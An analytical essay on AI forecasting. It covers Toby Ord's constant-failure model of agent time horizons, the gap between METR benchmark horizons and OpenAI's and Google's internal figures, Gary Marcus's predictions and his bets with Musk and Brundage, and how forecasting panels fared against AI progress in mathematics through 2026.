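The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a simple model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

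S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. The formula is the same as for radioactive decay. An agent with a 10-hour horizon completes half of all 10-hour tasks, a quarter of 20-hour tasks and an eighth of 30-hour tasks.

The formula gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h for an 80% success rate and about 0.0145h for 99%. The table applies the formula to an agent with a 10-hour horizon and compares the results with those from a logistic curve of the kind METR uses, with the same slope as GPT-5's.

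| Success rate needed | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 40 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |

An agent can have a 50% chance of completing a task longer than a working day and still be too risky to use for a ten-minute job where mistakes have serious consequences.

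Ord found that his model fitted METR's early data well for such a simple model, but it fits later AI models less well. According to figures tdo posted on LessWrong, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 0.18 times its 50% horizon, while Ord's model predicts 0.32. The ratio was about 0.25 for the best AI model of March 2025. GPT-5 therefore failed at short tasks more often than Ord's constant failure rate implies, but it did better on long ones. Its success rate on eight-hour tasks was about 26% according to METR's curve and 9% according to Ord's.

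A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent nearly always fails at one kind of task and rarely fails at another, its average success rate drops early and then levels off. Agents can also notice and fix their own mistakes, which the model does not include. Neither curve is reliable at 99%, because a few badly designed tasks could distort the result.

Ord's model also allows a rough check of Karpathy's estimate of a decade. By November 2026, the best models had reached a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, at which an agent would complete 87% of eight-hour tasks. Reaching 99% would take a horizon of about 550 hours. If horizons keep doubling every four months, agents would get there in 15 months and reach 99.9% roughly a year later. On these assumptions, each added nine takes about the same effort, as Karpathy said, but little more than a year. The calculation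 also assumes that real work is about as easy for agents as METR's tasks, and figures from inside two AI companies suggest that it is much harder.

### What OpenAI and Google found in their own work

The writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark results with the companies' records of their own work. METR hasn't tested every model, so he estimated the missing horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. For the same models at 80% success, he estimated that the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizons in AI 2027 were 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's.

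He also compared the companies' figures with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model as of 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes.

Google's number comes from the Gemini 4 Argon model card in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the company's method in more detail. An AI classifier judges whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI sorts the tasks by its estimate of how long a human would take and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. Agents still needed a lot of steering, with researchers stepping in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

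OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, with an updated method and figures for tasks that agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These numbers are consistent with Naam's claim that the internal 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the benchmark one. A logistic curve through the midpoints of the two bands puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubled roughly every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, but each curve is fitted to only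 two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the measured range.

Using 80% therefore makes the gap look larger, but there would be a gap without it. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks, that is still about 18 times its horizon of roughly two hours on OpenAI's own work.

### Is the gap as large as it looks?

One of the three objections Naam raises to his own analysis is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. That is a fair criticism of the exact ratios, but the 18-fold gap doesn't depend on the index.

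Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the two companies' models with the best model from anyone, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models only with its own. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hadn't released the same detail, and he called its secrecy irresponsible.

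The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't work, whereas people have completed many of METR's tasks. If, for example, 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.80/0.85 ≈ 0.94). Under Ord's model, this would cut its 80% horizon to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of about four, but probably not 33.

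Two more differences widen the gap. METR times people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates instead assume that one of its own researchers does the work, the same task would count as shorter, and so would the agent's horizon. OpenAI's November figures also count only unaided successes, so a task the agent finishes after a single hint doesn't raise its score, even if the agent saved someone most of a day.

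OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, which could bias the trend in either direction. An agent's success rate will rise as people learn which tasks suit it and fall as they trust it with harder work.

Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks a computer can mark, and such tasks leave out the messiness of real work. Transformer had made a similar complaint about METR's chart, and METR itself lists automatic scoring among the ways its tasks differ from real ones. METR also tells readers to expect horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and a ratio of 33 is only one and a half orders of magnitude. Naam is right that the chart gives a misleading picture of work inside a company, but wrong to conclude that the chart is therefore false.

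Naam's comparison with AI 2027 should use coding tasks like METR's, because the scenario's graph predicted time horizons on such tasks. Dividing his ratios (111/33 and 114/41) suggests that the graph was about three times too high on those tasks. But AI 2027's plot depends on AI doing real research, and if that is far harder for agents than METR's tasks, the scenario's later events should take longer than the graph implied.

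### Tests of judgment

Some of METR's newer tasks have no answer that a computer can check. For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people.

Designing an evaluation is a good test because METR does this work itself, and an automated AI researcher would have to be able to do it. But a score of zero doesn't distinguish nearly useful designs from hopeless ones, and the researchers who judged them may have high standards for work in their own field. Kapoor welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

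OpenAI's researchers also leave little of this kind of work to agents. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction in August 2026, although every type had grown since January. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. This doesn't prove that agents would plan badly, because researchers may want to keep these decisions for themselves.

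### Where agents became dependable

Agents have done much better at jobs that someone can specify precisely, such as writing a C compiler, which they had done by early 2026. OpenAI staff say coding agents excel at fixing research infrastructure problems. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

In September OpenAI also announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI was judging its own product, and the human direction is an important qualification because researchers often had to step in.

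An agent that succeeds half the time can still produce results like these if someone can tell which attempts worked. If its failures are independent, four tries give a 94% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5⁴), and seven give 99%. Writing a compiler suits this method especially well, because programmers can test each attempt by compiling existing programs and checking that they still work. Retrying helps much less if the agent keeps failing in the same way.

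By Cotra's count, Claude Opus 4.6 solved ten long METR tasks only some of the time. An agent can probably finish such tasks eventually by retrying, if it has good tests to check each attempt. Otherwise, a user would have to inspect every result.

Critics who expected coding agents to stay too unreliable for serious work were wrong by 2026, although agents still need supervision and their performance is very uneven. At OpenAI, they succeeded without help at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models, but researchers still relied on them heavily. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, and that the median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at list prices. Running time is a poor measure of the work's quality, but OpenAI also surveyed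 101 people about how much they valued the agents. In a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, even though agents failed to finish most two-to-four-hour tasks unaided that month.

Agents also did well on other checkable work, though the evidence comes more from tests than from jobs. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports that agents' scores on a machine learning engineering benchmark rose from 17% in 2024 to about 65% in early 2026. On professional-level cybersecurity problems, their scores rose from 15% to 93%. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Within OpenAI, agents succeeded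 without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, three times their success rate on the code that runs finished models. The critics were too pessimistic here as well, but agents' reliability still depended on the kind of task.

For work that depends on judgment, the reliability forecasts held up through November 2026. METR's results are few, but they are consistent with interviews in which OpenAI's own researchers criticized their agents' research judgment and the amount of "AI slop" they produced. The same interviews give reason to doubt that the forecasts will hold for a decade. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

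## How have Gary Marcus's predictions and bets fared?

Gary Marcus has published more dated claims than any other skeptic. Nearly all of his confident predictions for 2025 came true, but AI 2027 is consistent with most of them. He did worse on financial markets and mathematics. His best-known bet, against the policy researcher Miles Brundage, runs until the end of 2027.

### Why he rejected the scenario

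In May 2025, Marcus called AI 2027 a work of fiction, built from a long chain of unlikely events. To illustrate, he supposed that the story needed eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight would be 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion, which he concluded was much lower than his chance of being hit by an asteroid.

The calculation is weak. Marcus made up the 5% for the sake of argument, and using 80% for each step would give 17%. The steps also aren't independent, because an AI that automated research would make several of the later ones more likely. Marcus wrote that if one step came late, the rest of the timeline would move back, but his multiplication counts that delay as a failure. Any scenario this detailed, including a skeptic's, is very unlikely to come true exactly.

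His technical objections are better. He complained that AI 2027 never explains how each AI in the story becomes so much more capable than the last. Agent-2, for example, improves by training on synthetic data, meaning examples produced by AI. Marcus accepted that this works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody can check a made-up answer about what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. He added that self-driving car developers had used synthetic data for close to a decade and still hadn't solved driving.

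Language models hallucinate, or invent facts, and Marcus thinks they also generalize badly, so they fail in situations unlike their training data. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he listed persistent weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalization. His remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks that recognize patterns with conventional software that applies explicit rules and logic.

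Marcus's point about synthetic data has held up best. It implies fast progress on work that a computer can check and slower progress elsewhere, which is roughly what METR and OpenAI found in 2026. The AI 2027 team's revised estimate of uplift suggests he was also right to doubt that any company would have agents "great" at AI research by the end of 2025.

In November 2025, after Kokotajlo said he now expected AGI later, Marcus declared victory in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (Marcus). He wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027 and never had been. Declaring victory was premature, because a forecaster's change of mind doesn't resolve a forecast about 2027.

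### Twenty-five predictions for 2025

At the turn of the year, Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 in *Review of past predictions* and sorted them by confidence. One of the 17 high-confidence predictions reaffirmed three he had made an hour before OpenAI announced its o3 model. The table covers the other 24 predictions. "Easy" marks claims that most informed people would have accepted at the time.

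| Claim | Confidence | What happened in 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | High | None appeared | Right, easy |
| No system solves more than 4 of the 10 tasks in the Brundage bet | High | None did by Marcus's count, though no judges ruled on it | Probably right |
| Profits from AI models stay "modest or nonexistent" | High | Few companies apart from chip makers made money | Right, easy |
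| The US keeps "very little regulation" to protect consumers | High | Congress passed no broad AI law | Right, easy |
| AI safety institutes have little power to stop dangerous models | High | They remained advisory | Right, easy |
| Unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors continue (three claims) | High | All three did | Right, easy |
| Agents are "endlessly hyped" but unreliable outside narrow uses | High | They bungled errands, and coding agents began to work well only around December | Right |
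| No humanoid robot comes close to Rosie, the cartoon robot maid | High | An early home robot got damning reviews | Right, easy |
| OpenAI previews products long before release | High | It released o3 four months after previewing it | Mostly right |
| AI replaces few if any radiologists | High | Hospitals still relied on them | Right, easy |
| Driverless cars stay in a modest number of cities | High | By Marcus's count, about ten cities had them in May | Right, easy |
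| Copyright lawsuits continue | High | They did | Right, easy |
| Power use rises, and few companies disclose theirs | High | Both happened | Right, easy |
| AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | High | National employment barely changed | Right, easy |
| No company gains a lasting technical lead, and Europe roughly catches up | Medium | The top American companies were within about two months of each other, but Europe lagged | Mostly right |
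| Few companies or consumers adopt o3 widely | Medium | Before GPT-5, under 1% of free users and 7% of paying Plus users chose a "thinking" model on a given day | Probably right |
| Companies remain tentative about large-scale use | Medium | About 18% of US firms used AI at the end of the year | Mostly right |
| Valuations of major AI companies may start to fall | Medium | OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion | Wrong |
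| Sora, OpenAI's video generator, still has trouble with physics | Medium | Sora 2 still made physical mistakes | Right |
| Neurosymbolic AI becomes "much more prominent" | Medium | No agreed measure exists | Unclear |
| Generative AI plays an important part in a large cyberattack | Low | Anthropic reported a spying campaign that relied on Claude | Arguably right |
| No model makes a "GPT-5 level" leap | Low | GPT-5 came out and disappointed many people | Arguably right |

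In December 2025 Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. That count seems fair, and it is about what a forecaster should expect if "high confidence" means 90–95%. But 13 of the 16 high-confidence claims in the table were easy. Several also have no threshold. For example, hallucinations could have become ten times rarer and still "haunted" generative AI.

Only two entries clearly conflict with AI 2027. Marcus expected no company to have a lasting technical lead, while the scenario gave OpenBrain a clear one, and he was closer to the truth. He also thought valuations might fall in a year when AI 2027 had them rising quickly, and the scenario was closer. Counting his doubts about research agents, he was closer on two of the three claims on which he and AI 2027 differ, but three claims are too few to show who forecasts better.

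Marcus has been wrong about money more than once. He admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024, when he wasn't sure OpenAI could raise another large round. Others shared his worries the following August, when Fortune (2025) counted the disappointment over GPT-5 and the huge spending on data centers as warning signs for the stock market.

### A shorter list for 2026

| Claim | What had happened by early December 2026 | Verdict |
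|---|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | None had appeared | On course for 2026, easy; open for 2027 |
| Humanoid home robots are "all demo and very little product" | Roboticist Rodney Brooks said no humanoid in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person | Right so far, easy |
| Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI escalates | Marcus counted Claude Code as neurosymbolic | No agreed measure |
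| People will remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble | Revenue and investment kept growing quickly | Looks wrong |
| The backlash grows, AI becomes a midterm election issue, and Trump may distance himself from it | Altman was discussing an "AI backlash" in interviews, but an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" | Partly right |

Marcus's claim about a bubble is hard to refute because he allowed that valuations might rise before they fell. He can point to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which relayed a report in October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. But by July, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had exceeded the superforecasters' forecast for the end of the year. AI 2027 also predicted protests in 2026, so Marcus's claim about a backlash hardly distinguishes his forecast from that one.

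Marcus also expected his predictions to score worse in 2026 than in 2025, because the field had become more open to new ideas and might make real progress.

### Mathematics and Claude Code

Marcus's clearest miss, which is on neither list, was about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, forecast that AI would make rapid progress in the field, which Marcus called "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Within about a year AI was settling famous open problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939 (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*).

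Marcus had less excuse for this miss than most people, because two months earlier he had explained why synthetic data works well in mathematics and called the gains there considerable. If he had applied that argument to Schmidt's forecast, he would probably have taken it more seriously.

When OpenAI released a large set of results in October 2026, Marcus responded in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026). He wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or might be a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no use outside mathematics. He reasonably complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor the system's failure rate, which matters a lot for judging reliability. But this complaint is about what the results mean for general intelligence, and in 2025 he had dismissed a forecast that such progress would happen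 at all.

Coding agents also advanced faster than Marcus expected. In May 2025 he thought that agents like AI 2027's Agent-1 would probably be "just a demo, still being debugged" for years. Eleven months later, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he said that advance was Claude Code. He said it was still far from perfect, but agents of this kind had clearly left the demo stage.

He also called Claude Code a "massive vindication" of his views. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line file of conventional programming with 486 branch points, where the program chooses what to do by explicit rules, and he took this as proof that Anthropic had built a neurosymbolic system. Even if that reading is fair, it doesn't show that he expected coding agents to become useful so soon.

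### The bets with Musk and Brundage

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it wouldn't. An investor, Damion Hankejh, then offered to raise the stake to $10 million, as Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk didn't respond, but he would have lost. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists his forecast as a miss.

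Offering an even bet implies that Marcus thought he was more likely than not to win, and few people would risk a million dollars without being much surer than that. But we would have learned little about AI 2027 if he had won, because AI 2027 didn't predict such an AI for 2025 either. At the end of August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he had offered another million-dollar bet and again heard nothing.

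Marcus's bet with Brundage has much more detailed terms, which they set out on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks they listed by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both men promised to donate their own amount either way, so the bet only decides who picks the charities.

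Let p be the chance that AI passes. Brundage breaks even when the $2,000 he might win, weighted by p, equals the $20,000 he might lose, weighted by 1 − p:

2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), so p = 20,000/22,000 ≈ 91%

Brundage should therefore take the bet only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of passing, and Marcus should take it if he thinks the chance is any lower. Marcus's acceptance is consistent with an estimate of 5% or 85%. The two men added a note that correctly advises readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

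Even someone who found AI 2027 fairly convincing could have taken Marcus's side of the bet. If they gave AI a 60% chance of passing, they would expect to gain 0.4 × $20,000 − 0.6 × $2,000 = $6,800. If Marcus wins, that will be strong evidence against Brundage's confidence, but much weaker evidence against more moderate expectations.

In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Even strong believers in fast progress gave some single tasks less than a 91% chance. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave AI an 85% chance of writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases by the end of 2027.

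### Where the ten tasks stand

The judges will ask whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. AI can pass a task even if no company has attempted it, but Brundage can't use ten completely separate systems. The assessments below are rough because few of the tasks have a standard test.

| Task | Feasible in late 2026? | Main consideration |
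|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers | Possibly | Judging humor is harder to test than answering questions about the plot |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably | Metaculus forecasters gave a similar task 99% before 2030 |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations | Possibly | The writing is easier than getting every fact right |
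| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Unclear | Success at a few games wouldn't be enough |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably | Software can check that each cited case exists |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Partly | Agents have written a C compiler, but "reliably" and "bug-free" are demanding |
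| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | Not shown | Judges may disagree about quality |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | Not shown | Ren and Khoja gave 70% to an easier version by early 2028 |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Arguably | The best candidates are in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize |
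| Turn written proofs into a form that software can verify | Probably | AI must succeed on all 20 papers in the agreed test |

The bettors made the last task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The 20 papers must now rely mostly on theorems and definitions already in computer libraries of mathematics.

The discovery task could be the most disputed. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus wrote that such work needs sound logic, reliable causal reasoning and originality, and that AI did not have a firm grasp of any of them. The results in mathematics make his claim hard to defend for logic and probably for originality, but they are much weaker evidence about causal reasoning, which a scientist needs to explain an experiment.

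In September 2026 Marcus put the number of solved tasks at "approximately zero". That looks too low under the bet's rules, which count tasks that are feasible as well as those someone has demonstrated.

Marcus may still win. If AI fails at both the Pulitzer and the Oscar task, Brundage needs all eight of the others. If each has a 90% chance of success and they are independent, Brundage wins 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To reach 91%, he would need almost 99% on each task. The tasks aren't independent, since a better model would probably improve at most of them, so his chances are somewhat higher than 43%. But they are very unlikely to be as high as 91%, so Marcus still has the better side of the bet at these odds.

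### Who bet against AI 2027's authors?

The AI 2027 team invited skeptics to bet against the scenario and had confirmed two bets within weeks of publication. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the team's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Those odds roughly matched Jurkovic's median forecast of 2028, but Lifland's median was 2030, so by his forecast the team would probably lose.

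Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that AI 2027 would prove, by April 2028, less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post about 2026. He pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right, so the team needs only an 11% chance of winning to break even. The announcement still included a joke that these odds were "criminal" and amounted to giving Kulveit money, which suggests that at least one member of the team thought AI 2027 had less than an 11% chance of matching the older post.

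The team wanted more bets, but found that most offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Ten bets on that question would resolve together and provide little more evidence than one, so the team asked instead for conditional bets on what would happen if an explosion began.

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a bet that the American economy would stay "normal" until February 2029. In a passage Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer said he chose economic statistics because vague terms like AGI let people move the goalposts. He would win only if every condition on his list held, including unemployment of no more than 18%. Users of the prediction market Manifold gave him a 60% chance on those terms in *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* But unemployment of 15% would count as normal, so he could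 win despite enormous disruption.

Skeptics reveal more about their beliefs when they risk more than they can win. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Ho lose if inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't be enough.

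| Person betting against rapid progress | Risks | Could win | Break-even chance of the event they bet against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | $2,000 | $20,000 | 91% |
| Basch | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| Moll and Ho | $240,000 | $60,000 | 20% |
| Kulveit | $800 | $100 | 11% |

If these people bet only when they expected to gain, each put the chance of losing below the figure in the last column. Moll and Ho therefore made the fairly strong claim that explosive growth by 2033 has less than a one-in-five chance. Marcus claimed very little by accepting Brundage's odds. His essays are much better evidence of what he believes, although they rarely give a probability that anyone could score.

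## Did forecasting panels do better than either camp?

Unlike most skeptics' essays, forecasting panels produce numbers with fixed dates, and most respondents have no published argument to defend. The panels did better than the critics who expected a plateau, since even the general public's median forecasts were for steady improvement in AI. But the panels underestimated how fast AI would improve on hard problems, and in mathematics they were wrong by years or decades. AI 2027 mostly erred by predicting faster progress than occurred.

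### Who the forecasters were

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and climate change. Its 169 participants were either experts on these subjects or superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved so far.

The institute also runs LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has sent out five or six questions about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. LEAP pays each expert $2,000 for a full year and offers prizes for accuracy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Narayanan is one of the report's 23 authors, so the project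 isn't entirely separate from the two camps.

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected forecasts from 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and most had heard of the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter. The group leaned toward expecting fast AI progress. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, found that half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

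The largest group of specialists took part in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that different wordings of a question can produce very different answers. Having too many optimists should make a survey overestimate the pace of progress, but this one greatly underestimated it in mathematics.

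| Question | Who answered, and when | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 tournament | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | LEAP, mid-2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | 41% |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | LEAP, mid-2025 | Experts 55%, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
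| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP, April–May 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | LEAP, August–September 2025 | Experts 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | September 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem of that rank | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

### A gold medal at 2.3%

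AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, which gives them Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score.

A single surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But the participants also underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics, exam questions from many subjects, and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. All four questions depended on how quickly language models would improve, so the mistakes weren't independent, and it is probably fairer to count them as one big mistake.

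The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts, whose optimism had helped them forecast AI, were even further off at 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

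### A benchmark that outran the panel

FrontierMath is a set of original math problems that take mathematicians hours or days to solve. When LEAP asked about it in mid-2025, the best AI score was 19%. The median expert predicted 31% for the end of 2025, 55% for 2027 and 75% for 2030, and superforecasters gave similar forecasts. The public's median forecasts were 27%, 38% and 50%. LEAP didn't ask about 2026, but halfway between the 2025 and 2027 medians is 43% for experts and about 33% for the public. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

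The experts' stated uncertainty didn't cover this outcome either. LEAP also asked them what score AI had only a 25% chance of exceeding at the end of 2030, and their median answer was 93%. AI passed 93% more than four years before that date.

However, the panel made its forecasts about an older version of the test, and the 94% came after a correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If every error in the main set had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57% on the old version. The real effect was probably smaller, but it could account for part of the jump. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

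Other evidence suggests that most of the improvement was real. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

Forecasters made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. Todd predicted a best score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast among experts, superforecasters and the public. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

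### Three hours by December, or by May?

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the three groups. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd dates the result to April, when Anthropic announced the model. It exceeded only the public's median, but almost eight months of the year remained.

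AI 2027 erred in the other direction on the same measure. Its graph required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and the best measured horizon was still shorter than that in May 2026. The scenario was at least four months early, while the panel will probably prove to have been several months late.

LEAP also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In some earlier models, the 80% horizon was between 18% and 25% of the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the 50% horizon of a working week in November 2026 implies an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, so AI may already have reached eight hours.

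### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Many panelists in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) expected AI to take a long time to solve the rest. They cited this slow rate, and thought that a solution would need new concepts and that AI could only apply known techniques. More optimistic panelists replied that proofs are easy to verify and that AI was already improving quickly at mathematics.

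Some of the low forecasts reflected the prize's rules. The institute waits at least two years after publication before making an award, so a panelist who thought the question required an award had good reason to give 2027 almost no chance. The experts' 20% for 2030 is the fairer test, because an award would be possible by then.

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) says about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. The mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute subject expertise.

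The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026) describes the work in more detail. A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved its agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and had them build on that solution. They proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed at a point in finite time. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the proof into a form that the program Lean could check.

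On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses. Roman Sauer recognized a technique from his own research in the solutions to two almost unrelated problems, and still called the solutions "deeply creative". His response weakens the contrast some panelists had drawn between known techniques and creativity, because the creative step here was seeing where a known technique would work.

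In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) called the hypothesis perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics and noted that others had independently verified the proof.

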